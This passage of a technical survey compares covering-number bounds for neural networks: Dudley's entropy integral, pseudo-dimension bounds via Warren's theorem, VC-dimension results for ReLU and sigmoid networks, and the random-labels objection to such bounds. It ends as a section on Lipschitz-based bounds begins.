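# Covering number bounds for neural networks: the norm-based, pseudo-dimension, Lipschitz and spectral approaches compared

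## Covering numbers and how they bound test error

The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain the set. It can measure the size of infinite sets. For example, a line segment of length 2 has infinitely many points, but ten intervals of length 0.2 cover it. In statistical learning theory, the set is a class of functions, such as all the functions a neural network can compute as its weights vary, and the radius is an accuracy $\varepsilon$. The covering number is then the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The logarithm of this number, called the metric entropy, bounds the gap between a network's error rate on its training examples and its error rate on new examples from the same source.

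Some bounds on the covering number of a neural network class depend mainly on how many weights the network has, while others depend on how large the weights are. The same chain of inequalities turns each of them into a bound on test error.

### The network class and its distances

A feedforward network multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $A_1$, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma_1$ to the result, multiplies by a second matrix $A_2$, and so on through $L$ weight layers:

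$$F(x)=\sigma_L\big(A_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(A_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(A_1x)\cdots)\big).$$

The nonlinearity is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Let $P$ be the total number of weights, $u$ the number of computing units, $w$ the largest width (the most entries in the input or in any layer's output) and $k$ the number of outputs, one for each class label. The function class $\mathcal F$ consists of all networks of one fixed shape, often with limits on the size of the matrices. The training sample consists of $m$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, drawn independently from one unknown distribution, where $y_i$ is the correct label of $x_i$.

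Saying that two functions are "within $\varepsilon$" of each other requires a distance. The strictest choice is the largest difference over all possible inputs, which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) uses. This is too strict for some simple classes, such as the threshold functions on the real line, which jump from 0 to 1 at some point $t$. Any two of them differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite set of functions covers them all at an accuracy below 1/2. On a sample of $m$ points, however, they produce at most $m+1$ different patterns of values.

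Most of the theory therefore compares functions only on $m$ points, and uses one of two distances:

$$d_2(f,g)=\sqrt{\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|f(x_i)-g(x_i)\|^2},\qquad d_\infty(f,g)=\max_{i}\|f(x_i)-g(x_i)\|.$$

The $\ell_2$ distance averages over the points, while the $\ell_\infty$ distance takes the worst point. An average never exceeds a maximum, so a cover in the $\ell_\infty$ distance is also a cover in the $\ell_2$ distance, and the $\ell_2$ covering number is never larger than the $\ell_\infty$ one. *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity* (Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani, 2022) defines the uniform covering number as the largest covering number that any choice of $m$ input points can produce. Below, $N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)$ is the uniform covering number in the $\ell_2$ distance. It depends on the class $\mathcal F$, the accuracy $\varepsilon$ and the sample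 size $m$, but not on the particular data.

Some definitions also require the functions in the cover to belong to the class. This matters little, since a cover at accuracy $\varepsilon$ that uses functions outside the class yields a cover at accuracy $2\varepsilon$ that uses only members of the class.

A simple example is a network with one weight, $x\mapsto ax$, where $a$ and $x$ both lie in $[-1,1]$. The functions with weights $a$ and $b$ differ at $x$ by $|a-b|\,|x|$, which is at most $|a-b|$, so a cover of the interval of possible weights also gives a cover of the functions. This takes $\lceil 1/\varepsilon\rceil$ intervals of length $2\varepsilon$ (the brackets mean rounding up), with the midpoint of each as a weight in the cover. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the cover has ten functions, with weights $-0.9,-0.7,\dots,0.9$, and the metric entropy is $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. If the sample contains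 the point $x=1$, the $\ell_\infty$ distance equals $|a-b|$ exactly, and no smaller cover exists. With $P$ weights, a grid has on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^P$ points, so the metric entropy grows like $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Why a finite cover helps

If a class has only finitely many functions, a bound on the gap between training and test error is easy to get. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average loss of one fixed function on $m$ examples strays far from its true mean, and adding up these chances over the class covers all the functions at once. For a loss with values in $[0,1]$ and a class $\mathcal H$ of $|\mathcal H|$ functions, Petersen and Zech obtain, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a gap of at most

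$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

for every function in the class. The size of the class enters only through its logarithm, and this is why metric entropy is the natural quantity. With 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, ten functions give a gap of about 0.020, and ten million functions give about 0.033.

An infinite class with a finite cover can be treated almost like a finite class. One applies the inequality to the functions in the cover, then replaces each function in the class with its nearest neighbour in the cover. This changes the training loss and the test loss by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ each. A smaller $\varepsilon$ reduces this extra error but requires a larger cover, so one picks the $\varepsilon$ that balances the two. Using a single $\varepsilon$ makes the bound much looser than necessary, and a tighter argument needs three more definitions.

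### Margin, ramp loss and Rademacher complexity

A classifier's error is all or nothing, so a tiny change in the network's outputs can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Closeness in the distances above would then tell us nothing about closeness in error. The usual remedy is the margin, the network's output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class:

$$M(f(x),y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\neq y}f(x)_j.$$

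A wrong answer has a margin of zero or less. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to a chosen value $\gamma$, and stays at 0 for larger margins. With $\gamma=1$, a network that outputs 2.0 for the correct class and 1.5 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.5 and a ramp loss of 0.5, even though its answer is right.

The ramp loss is never smaller than the all-or-nothing error, so a bound on its mean also bounds the test error. It also changes gradually with the network's outputs, so a cover of the networks at accuracy $\gamma\varepsilon/2$ gives a cover of their ramp losses at accuracy $\varepsilon$. However, correctly classified training examples with a margin below $\gamma$ now count partly as errors. A larger $\gamma$ makes the class of losses easier to cover but raises the training loss.

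Write $\mathcal F_\gamma$ for the class of ramp losses, that is, the functions that send an example $z=(x,y)$ to the ramp loss of some network in $\mathcal F$. The Rademacher complexity of a class $\mathcal G$ on a sample $z_1,\dots,z_m$ is

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E_{\sigma}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,g(z_i),$$

where each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It measures how well the functions in the class can correlate, on average, with random signs attached to the sample. A single function has complexity 0. For functions with values in $[0,1]$ the maximum is 1/2, which a class attains if it can take the value 1 wherever the sign is positive and 0 everywhere else.

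The link to test error is a standard theorem, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use in the following form. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sample, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$\Pr[f\text{ errs}]\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_\gamma)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $\widehat R_\gamma(f)$ is the average ramp loss on the training sample. (Their lemma prints $\ln(1/\delta)$, but its proof gives $\ln(2/\delta)$.)

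The factor 2 comes from symmetrization, which replaces the unknown true mean of each loss with its average on a second, imaginary sample of $m$ examples. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so each difference can be multiplied by a random sign. Separating the terms from the two samples then gives two Rademacher complexities. The last term accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative sample. Changing one example changes the class's largest gap between true mean and sample average by at most $1/m$, so by McDiarmid's inequality this gap is close to its mean with high probability. The same inequality lets us use the complexity on the observed sample in place of its mean over all samples.

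With 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, the last term is about 0.02, so whether the bound is informative depends almost entirely on the Rademacher complexity.

### Dudley's entropy integral

The simplest way from a cover to Rademacher complexity again uses one accuracy. Kakade, in *Uniform and Empirical Covering Numbers*, a set of lecture notes, derives a bound of the form

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)\le\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal G,m)}{m}}\right\}.$$

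The main tool is Massart's lemma, which bounds the Rademacher complexity of a finite set of $n$ functions by $r\sqrt{2\ln n/m}$ if each function has root-mean-square size at most $r$ on the sample. The factor $r$ makes the bound loose. A fine approximation requires many functions, and the bound uses the full size $r$ for all of them, even though most differ from one another only in small details.

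Dudley's entropy integral removes this waste by using all accuracies together. For a class $\mathcal G$ with values in $[0,1]$,

$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal G)\le\inf_{0<\alpha\le1}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal G,m)}\;d\varepsilon\right\}.$$

The idea goes back to Richard Dudley's 1967 work on Gaussian processes. The proof uses an argument called chaining and is short enough to give here.

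1. For each $j=0,1,2,\dots$ take the smallest cover $T_j$ at accuracy $\alpha_j=2^{-j}$. At accuracy 1 the zero function alone is enough, so $T_0=\{0\}$. Let $c_j(g)$ be the element of $T_j$ nearest to $g$.

2. Write each function as a chain of corrections, from coarse to fine, with a remainder:
$$g=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(c_j(g)-c_{j-1}(g)\big)+\big(g-c_n(g)\big).$$

3. The remainder has root-mean-square size at most $\alpha_n$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it adds at most $\alpha_n$ to the Rademacher complexity.

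4. Each correction is small, because both of its ends lie close to $g$: its size is at most $\alpha_j+\alpha_{j-1}=3\alpha_j$. There are at most $|T_j|\,|T_{j-1}|\le|T_j|^2$ different corrections at level $j$. Massart's lemma bounds their contribution by $6\alpha_j\sqrt{\ln|T_j|/m}$.

5. Since $\alpha_j=2(\alpha_j-\alpha_{j+1})$, the sum of these contributions is 12 times a sum of rectangles that fit under the curve $\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon)/m}$. The integral is therefore at least as large as the sum. Stopping at the last level with $\alpha_n>2\alpha$ leaves a remainder of at most $4\alpha$.

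So the proof uses large covers only at fine accuracies, where the corrections are small. The constants 4 and 12 are artifacts of halving the accuracy at each step.

Published versions differ slightly in scaling. Bartlett and colleagues leave the factor $1/m$ out of the squared distance, and their integral runs up to $\sqrt m$ instead of 1. The result has been proved twice in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked every step from symmetrization to the tail bound, as well as an entropy integral with the same constants, 4 and 12. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved the integral bound for a wider family of random processes. People planned the proofs in their library of about 30,000 lines, and an AI agent wrote them.

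Putting the integral into the previous theorem gives the bound on test error that all the later covering numbers feed into:

$$\Pr[f\text{ errs}]\le\widehat R_\gamma(f)+2\inf_{0<\alpha\le1}\left\{4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt m}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F_\gamma,m)}\,d\varepsilon\right\}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound holds for a class fixed before the sample is seen. The weight norms of a trained network are known only after training, so Bartlett and colleagues apply their bound to a list of possible norm limits and divide $\delta$ among them, which adds some logarithmic terms.

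### Three shapes of metric entropy

The bound from the integral depends on how fast the metric entropy grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For neural networks, this growth nearly always follows one of three patterns.

**Logarithmic growth, $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.** This is the pattern of a grid over $P$ weights. The integral converges all the way down to zero, so one can let $\alpha$ go to 0:

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le12\sqrt{\frac Pm}\int_0^1\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\,d\varepsilon=12\cdot\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\sqrt{\frac Pm}\approx10.6\sqrt{\frac Pm}.$$

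The error is of order $\sqrt{P/m}$. Kakade, in *Dudley's Theorem and Packing Numbers*, works through the same case and compares it with the single-accuracy bound, which gives $\sqrt{P\ln m/m}$, so chaining removes the factor $\sqrt{\ln m}$. If the entropy is $P\ln(C/\varepsilon)$ with a constant $C>1$, the integral of $\sqrt{\ln(C/\varepsilon)}$ from 0 to 1 is at most $\sqrt{\ln C}+\sqrt\pi/2$, so the bound grows no faster than $\sqrt{\ln C}$ as $C$ increases. This will matter for bounds in which products of weight norms appear inside a logarithm.

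The numerical constants, however, are large enough that twice the Rademacher bound falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds about $450P$, or 450 training examples for every weight.

**Inverse-square growth, $R^2/\varepsilon^2$.** Here $R$ is some measure of the size of the weights and the data, divided by the margin. The square root of the entropy is $R/\varepsilon$, whose integral from $\alpha$ to 1 is $R\ln(1/\alpha)$. This diverges as $\alpha$ goes to 0, and the cut-off in Dudley's inequality becomes essential. With $\alpha=1/\sqrt m$,

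$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\frac{4}{\sqrt m}+\frac{6R\ln m}{\sqrt m}.$$

The best choice is $\alpha=3R/\sqrt m$, which changes the logarithm slightly but leaves the order at $R\ln(m)/\sqrt m$. The *Note on Refined Dudley Integral Covering Number Bound*, which treats all powers of $1/\varepsilon$ together, lists $\sqrt{\ln m/m}$ for this case. By the calculation above, that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$. Covering at a single accuracy would give only $\sqrt R\,m^{-1/4}$, so chaining improves the exponent of $m$ here.

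**Faster polynomial growth, $\varepsilon^{-p}$ with $p>2$.** The integral of $\varepsilon^{-p/2}$ from $\alpha$ to 1 is at most $\frac{2}{p-2}\alpha^{-(p-2)/2}$, which blows up quickly for small $\alpha$. The two terms in Dudley's bound balance at $\alpha=m^{-1/p}$, and

$$\mathrm{Rad}\le\left(4+\frac{24}{p-2}\right)m^{-1/p}.$$

This rate is slow. Halving the error requires four times as many examples under the first pattern, but $2^p$ times as many under this one, or 1,024 times as many when $p=10$. When $p<2$, the integral converges at zero and the error is of order $1/\sqrt m$.

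| Metric entropy | Error rate from Dudley's integral | Error rate from a single accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{P/m}$ | $\sqrt{P\ln m/m}$ |
| $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ | $R\ln(m)/\sqrt m$ | $\sqrt R\,m^{-1/4}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{-p}$, $p>2$ | $m^{-1/p}$ | $m^{-1/(p+2)}$ |

The metric entropy can also depend on $m$. Kakade's example is the class of non-decreasing functions with values in $[-1,1]$. We can approximate such a function by cutting the range into about $1/\varepsilon$ bands and recording, for each band, the first of the $m$ points at which the function rises above it. This gives at most about $m^{1/\varepsilon}$ combinations and a metric entropy of $\ln(m)/\varepsilon$. The factor $\ln m$ doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$, so it comes out of the integral, and the error rate is $\sqrt{\ln m/m}$.

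### The trivial cover

Every class with values in $[0,1]$ has a finite cover on $m$ points, whatever the functions are. Split $[0,1]$ into $\lceil1/(2\varepsilon)\rceil$ intervals of length at most $2\varepsilon$, and round each of the $m$ values of a function to the midpoint of its interval. No value moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and the number of possible results is at most

$$\left\lceil\frac1{2\varepsilon}\right\rceil^m.$$

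At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the trivial cover has $5^m$ elements, a metric entropy of about $1.6m$. This cover uses no information about the class, so it gives no useful bound on test error. In Dudley's integral, the square root of the entropy contributes a factor of $\sqrt m$, which cancels the $1/\sqrt m$ in front. The resulting bound on the Rademacher complexity is therefore at least 1/2, the largest value possible, for any number of examples.

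A bound on metric entropy is therefore useful only if it is well below $m$ at moderate accuracies. The bound $P\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ meets this condition only when there are far fewer weights than training examples. For a network with ten million weights and 60,000 training images, the grid over the weights has a metric entropy more than 160 times that of the trivial cover at small $\varepsilon$.

A tighter count of the same functions cannot always fix this. Bartlett and colleagues point out that neural networks in standard configurations can fit every possible labelling of their training set. If a class can do so with margin $\gamma$, then $\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_\gamma)$ is exactly 1/2, and the theorem above gives a bound of at least 1 on the error rate. A useful bound then requires a smaller class, for example one whose weights are limited so that it cannot fit arbitrary labels at that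 margin. For entropy of the form $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, $R$ must be well below $\sqrt m$. The number of weights can exceed the number of examples by any factor, as long as the limits on the weights keep $R$ that small.

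## The pseudo-dimension route: counting sign patterns

A grid over the weights gives a good cover only if a small change in the weights makes a small change in the function. This fails in a deep network with unbounded weights, where a slight change to one weight can change the output by any amount. The oldest solution is to count the sign patterns that the network can produce on $m$ points. For many activation functions, this count has a bound that depends only on $m$ and the network's architecture, however large the weights are.

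### Shattering and pseudo-dimension

A class of functions with values 0 and 1 shatters a set of $n$ points if it can produce all $2^n$ labellings of them. Its VC-dimension (Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension) is the size of the largest set it shatters. The pseudo-dimension extends this to real-valued functions by giving each point $x_i$ its own threshold $r_i$ and recording only whether $f(x_i)$ lies above it. It is the largest number $D$ of points for which some choice of thresholds lets the class produce all $2^D$ patterns of above and below.

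The one-weight network $x\mapsto ax$ has $D=1$. With two points, each with its own threshold, the answer at each point changes at one value of $a$. These two values cut the line of possible weights into three intervals, so at most three of the four patterns can occur.

For neural networks, the VC-dimension and the pseudo-dimension are almost the same. Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *Neural Network Learning*, feed the threshold to the network as an extra input and add a unit that compares it with the network's output. The pseudo-dimension of the original network is then at most the VC-dimension of the enlarged one, which has two more weights.

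### From dimension to cover

For functions with values in $[0,1]$ and $m\ge D$, Anthony and Bartlett show that

$$\ln N(\varepsilon,\mathcal F,m)\le D\ln\frac{em}{\varepsilon D}.$$

They prove it for the $\ell_\infty$ distance, so it also holds for the $\ell_2$ distance.

To see why, round every function value down to a multiple of $\varepsilon$, much as in the trivial cover. One function for each rounded pattern is then enough for a cover. The rounded values have $q+1$ levels, where $q=\lfloor1/\varepsilon\rfloor$, with $q$ thresholds between them. There could be as many as $(q+1)^m$ patterns, but a class of pseudo-dimension $D$ has at most

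$$\sum_{i=0}^{D}\binom mi q^i\;\le\;\left(\frac{em}{\varepsilon D}\right)^D.$$

Anthony and Bartlett obtain this count with linear algebra, but there is also a short proof by induction on the number of points. It shows that any $n$ distinct patterns shatter at least $n$ pairs, where a pair is a subset of the points together with a threshold for each point in it. (The empty subset counts as one pair.) We set the last point aside and group the patterns by their level there. By induction, each group shatters at least as many pairs on the remaining points as it has patterns. If $j$ groups shatter the same pair, that pair is counted $j$ times. But these groups have $j$ different levels at the last point, with at least $j-1$ thresholds between them, and adding the last point with any of these thresholds gives a larger pair that the whole set shatters. These larger pairs make up for the $j-1$ extra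 counts. No pair with more than $D$ points can be shattered, and there are $\binom mi q^i$ pairs with $i$ points, which gives the sum.

The metric entropy therefore grows with $\ln m$, while the trivial cover's grows with $m$. With 60,000 examples, $D=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 970, compared with about 97,000 for the trivial cover.

For two classes and a network with one output, the ramp loss rises or falls steadily with the output, so the class of losses has a pseudo-dimension of at most $D$. Dudley's integral then gives

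$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F_\gamma)\le12\sqrt{\frac Dm}\left(\sqrt{\ln\frac{em}{D}}+\frac{\sqrt\pi}2\right).$$

The error is of order $\sqrt{D\ln(m/D)/m}$. With these constants, twice the right-hand side falls below 1 only when $m$ exceeds about $9{,}600D$.

### Warren's theorem

We still have to bound $D$ for a given network. The main idea is to fix the inputs and treat the output as a function of the weights. The output is a polynomial in the weights as long as no ReLU unit switches between passing on its input and outputting zero.

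*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a network that has one input and two hidden ReLU units, $y=w_3\sigma(w_1x)+w_4\sigma(w_2x)$. Depending on which hidden units are on, $y$ equals $0$, $w_3w_1x$, $w_4w_2x$ or the sum of the last two. The sign of $y$ is therefore determined by the signs of five polynomials in the weights: $w_1x$, $w_2x$ and the three possible outputs other than $0$.

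This turns the problem into counting the sign patterns of polynomials. In one variable the answer is simple: $m$ polynomials of degree $d$ have at most $md$ roots between them, which cut the line into at most $md+1$ intervals, and no sign changes inside an interval. In $n$ variables the roots become surfaces that cut the space into regions. Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns of $m\ge n$ polynomials by

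$$2\left(\frac{2emd}{n}\right)^n.$$

The proof of Warren's theorem relies on Bézout's theorem, which limits how many times surfaces of given degrees can meet. For 100 linear functions of two variables, Warren's theorem gives an upper bound of about 148,000 sign patterns. The true maximum is 5,051, the number of regions into which 100 lines can cut a plane. If the 100 signs could be chosen independently, there would be about $10^{30}$ patterns. The bound is far from exact, but for a fixed number of variables it grows only as a power of $m$, which is enough to bound $D$.

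Hugh Warren proved the result in 1968 while studying approximation by polynomials, apparently unaware that John Milnor had published a similar one in 1964. Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum brought it into learning theory in the 1990s.

### The upper bound, layer by layer

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues apply Warren's theorem once per layer. Let $u_i$ be the number of units in layer $i$, and let $P_i$ be the number of weights, including biases, in layers 1 to $i$. Fix $m$ inputs and a threshold for each.

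1. The input to each first-layer unit, on each example, is a linear function of the first-layer weights. There are $mu_1$ such functions, and they have at most $2(2emu_1/P_1)^{P_1}$ sign patterns. Cut the weight space into one region for each pattern. Within a region, every first-layer unit is either on or off for each example.

2. Within each region, the input to a second-layer unit is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights of the first two layers. Apply Warren's theorem again and cut each region into smaller ones, so that the second-layer units are also fixed.

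3. Continue in this way. At layer $i$ the polynomials have degree $i$ and involve $P_i$ weights. At the last layer, count the signs of the output minus its threshold.

Multiplying the counts gives the number $K$ of patterns of above and below that the network can produce:

$$K\le\prod_{i=1}^{L}2\left(\frac{2em\,i\,u_i}{P_i}\right)^{P_i}.$$

If the network shatters $D$ points, then $K=2^D$ when $m=D$. The left side is exponential in $D$ and the right side only polynomial, which limits how large $D$ can be. With $R=\sum_i i\,u_i$ and more than two units,

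$$D\le L+\Big(\sum_{i=1}^LP_i\Big)\log_2\!\big(4eR\log_2(2eR)\big).$$

The sum of the $P_i$ is at most $PL$, so $D$ is of order $PL\log P$.

The factor $L$ appears because the first-layer weights enter the polynomials of every later layer, and the proof counts them again at each layer. It counts weights near the output fewer times. If the units are step functions, which output only 0 or 1, the output of a layer is constant within each region. Each weight then enters only its own layer's polynomials, so the proof counts it once and the bound drops to order $P\log P$.

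For example, a small network for images of 784 pixels, with two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, has 88,500 weights. The formula gives $D\le3.9$ million, about 44 times the number of weights. This bound on $D$ is 64 times the number of images in a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, so the resulting bound on test error is vacuous.

### The lower bound

The order of this upper bound cannot be improved by much. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues construct ReLU networks with at most $P$ weights and $L$ layers whose VC-dimension is at least a constant times $PL\log(P/L)$. This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant factor unless the number of layers is nearly proportional to the number of weights.

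The construction stores the labels in the weights. It uses $n$ weights $a_1,\dots,a_n$, each a binary fraction with $q$ digits, and $nq$ input points, one for each pair $(i,j)$. The label of the point $(i,j)$ is the $j$-th digit of $a_i$. The first layer selects $a_i$, and the later layers read off its digits and output the $j$-th. Since the digits can be chosen freely, the network can produce every labelling of the $nq$ points. In earlier work, the network read one digit at a time, which allows $q$ to be proportional to $L$ and gives a lower bound of order $PL$. Reading a block of $r$ digits takes five layers and roughly $r2^r$ weights, and choosing $r=\frac12\log_2(P/L)$ adds the logarithmic factor to this bound.

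The method cannot give a stronger bound, because a piecewise linear network can extract the last digit of a $q$-digit binary number only if $q$ is at most of order $L\log(P/L)$. The same construction with $r=1$ shows that another upper bound in the paper, of order $Pu$, is the best possible in terms of the numbers of weights and units.

These networks do not resemble trained ones. The construction uses weights of about $2^{q+2}$ to tell neighbouring fractions apart, which is about $5\times10^{30}$ for numbers with $q = 100$ digits.

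### Sigmoid networks

The standard sigmoid, $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$, is not a polynomial on any interval, so the regions used in the previous argument don't exist. Some restriction on the activation function is also necessary to keep the VC-dimension finite. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) recalls that the class of functions $x\mapsto\mathrm{sgn}(\sin(ax))$ has infinite VC-dimension, although it has only one weight, $a$. Anthony and Bartlett describe an activation function that looks much like the sigmoid but makes the VC-dimension of a small network infinite.

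For the standard sigmoid itself the dimension is finite. If every unit, including the output, is a sigmoid, Anthony and Bartlett prove

$$D\le\big((P+2)u\big)^2+11(P+2)u\log_2\!\big(18(P+2)u^2\big).$$

The 2 added to $P$ comes from the extra unit that compares the output with a threshold. For the 88,500-weight network above, with its 201 units changed to sigmoids, the formula gives about $3.2\times10^{14}$, about 80 million times the ReLU figure.

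Most of that difference comes from how the proof handles exponentials. In the 1990s, Marek Karpinski and Angus Macintyre replaced Bézout's theorem with a result of Askold Khovanskii on surfaces whose equations contain exponentials. The limit on the number of pieces then includes a factor of about $2^{q^2/2}$, where $q$ is now the number of exponentials. The count involves up to $P$ surfaces at a time, and each surface's equation contains one exponential per unit, so $q$ is about $Pu$ and the logarithm of the factor is about $(Pu)^2/2$.

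Lower bounds are far smaller than the upper bound. A sigmoid with very large incoming weights approximates a step function, and one with very small incoming weights is almost linear. Sigmoid networks can therefore approximate networks of step and linear units on any finite set of points, including a version of the digit-reading construction. This gives a lower bound of order $PL\log(P/L)$, or $P^2$ for very deep networks. In such networks $u$ can be proportional to $P$, so the upper bound is of order $P^4$.

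Anthony and Bartlett called this a "considerable gap" in 1999, and it seems to have stayed open. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still starts from the same upper bound for general sigmoid networks. It improves the bound only for depth-two networks in which the biases alone can vary, where the VC-dimension is at most of order $u\log u$. *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (2024) attributes the large bounds for such activations to the limits of current mathematics. This explanation is plausible, since nobody has found a sigmoid network that comes near the upper bound, but it is unproven.

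The gap also exists for more recent activation functions. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies SiLU, GELU and Mish, three smooth relatives of the ReLU. All three are Pfaffian functions, meaning their derivatives are polynomials in the input and the function's own building blocks, so Khovanskii's method applies. The pseudo-dimension is at most of order $L^4w^6$, up to logarithms. A network with $L$ layers of width $w$ has about $Lw^2$ weights and $Lw$ units, so this is again $(Pu)^2$. Suitable scaling of the weights brings each of these functions arbitrarily close to the ReLU, so the ReLU lower bound carries over.

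| Activation | Upper bound on $D$ | Largest known $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Step function | $P\log P$ | $P\log P$ |
| Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | $PL\log P$, and $Pu$ | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| Piecewise polynomial | $PL^2+PL\log P$, and $Pu$ | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| Standard sigmoid | $(Pu)^2$ | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| SiLU, GELU, Mish | $(Pu)^2$, up to logarithms | $PL\log(P/L)$ |
| Sine | none | infinite |

(Constants are left out.)

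### Weight size, margin and data

The pseudo-dimension does not depend on the size of the weights. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights by a small positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$. If the original networks shatter a set of points, the rescaled networks shatter it too, with thresholds multiplied by $c^L$. Limiting every weight to $[-0.001,0.001]$ therefore leaves $D$ unchanged.

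The distance between the outputs and the thresholds shrinks, but the pseudo-dimension ignores that too. A sign pattern counts the same whether an output clears its threshold by 10 or by $10^{-30}$. Anthony and Bartlett find that the pseudo-dimension therefore gives no better guarantee for classifiers with large margins than the VC-dimension does. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …* (Bartlett, 1996) had already shown that if a large sigmoid network has small weights and a small squared error on its training examples, its test error depends on the size of the weights and not on their number.

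The bound does not depend on the actual data either, because $D$ refers to the worst possible set of inputs. Even modest knowledge of the inputs can lower it a great deal. In *The VC Dimension and Pseudodimension of Two-Layer Neural Networks with Discrete Inputs*, Bartlett and Williamson study two-layer sigmoid networks whose inputs are integers between $-B$ and $B$. They show that the number of examples needed grows no faster than $P\log(PB)$, where the best earlier bound was of order $P^4$. For such inputs, a change of variables turns the exponentials into polynomials, so Warren's theorem applies again.

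The next route covers the weights directly. Its bound depends on network size in a similar way, but also logarithmically on the weight norms.

### The objection from random labels

Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on random labels, and the networks fitted them. This result is a serious objection to any bound that depends only on the network's shape and the number of examples.

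Suppose a network with two possible answers fits $m$ random labels perfectly. Its training error is 0, but its error on new examples is 1/2 because their labels are random too. If a bound on the gap between these errors depends only on the network's shape and $m$, and holds for every data distribution, it must be at least 1/2. Training the same network on the true labels changes neither the shape nor $m$, so the bound is still at least 1/2, even if the test error is 1 percent. With ten classes, the bound is at least 9/10.

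Better constants or a sharper count of sign patterns cannot help, since the argument does not depend on how the bound was derived. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani cite the work of Zhang and Bengio's group among the arguments that uniform convergence (a guarantee for all functions in a class at once) may not fully explain how neural networks perform. However, the argument does not rule out bounds on smaller classes, such as those with limited weight norms, if networks trained on true labels belong to them and networks trained on random labels do not.

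### When there are many examples

The objection no longer applies once $m$ is well above $D$, because a network cannot fit arbitrary labels on more than $D$ points. The pseudo-dimension bound then guarantees a small gap for every setting of the weights, every training method and every distribution of data. For the worst distribution, the bound is also close to the best possible, because the VC-dimension determines, up to constants and logarithms, how many examples any learning method needs. The bound also requires no limit on the weights, which helps when they are large. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani observed that bounds based on Lipschitz constants can be worse than the classic VC bounds.

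However, with the constants from Dudley's integral, the ReLU network with 88,500 weights would need about 37 billion examples. Statisticians instead use these bounds by letting the network grow slowly as the sample grows. Ding and colleagues do this for regression with smooth activations, and their error depends on an effective sample size of $m/(L^4w^6)$, which must be at least 1. For three layers of width 100, reaching 1 takes $8\times10^{13}$ examples.

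Bounds on the dimension also limit what small networks can compute. For example, consider a network that stores $n$ bits and returns the one at a given position. If the stored bits are treated as adjustable weights, the network can shatter $n$ points, so its VC-dimension is at least $n$. From the upper bound $(Pu)^2$, Pascal Koiran deduced that a sigmoid network needs at least on the order of $n^{1/4}$ units for this task. The best known construction uses about $\sqrt n$, so a sharper bound on the dimension of sigmoid networks could narrow that gap too.

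## The Lipschitz route: covering the weights

Sign-pattern counting does not use the size of the weights. If every weight is bounded, a grid over the weights gives a good cover for deep networks too, because a small change in the weights then changes the output only by a limited amount. A function is Lipschitz with constant $C$ if moving its argument by a distance $t$ changes its value by at most $Ct$.

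### Three meanings of "Lipschitz"

Work on covering numbers applies this word to three different things, and they lead to very different bounds.

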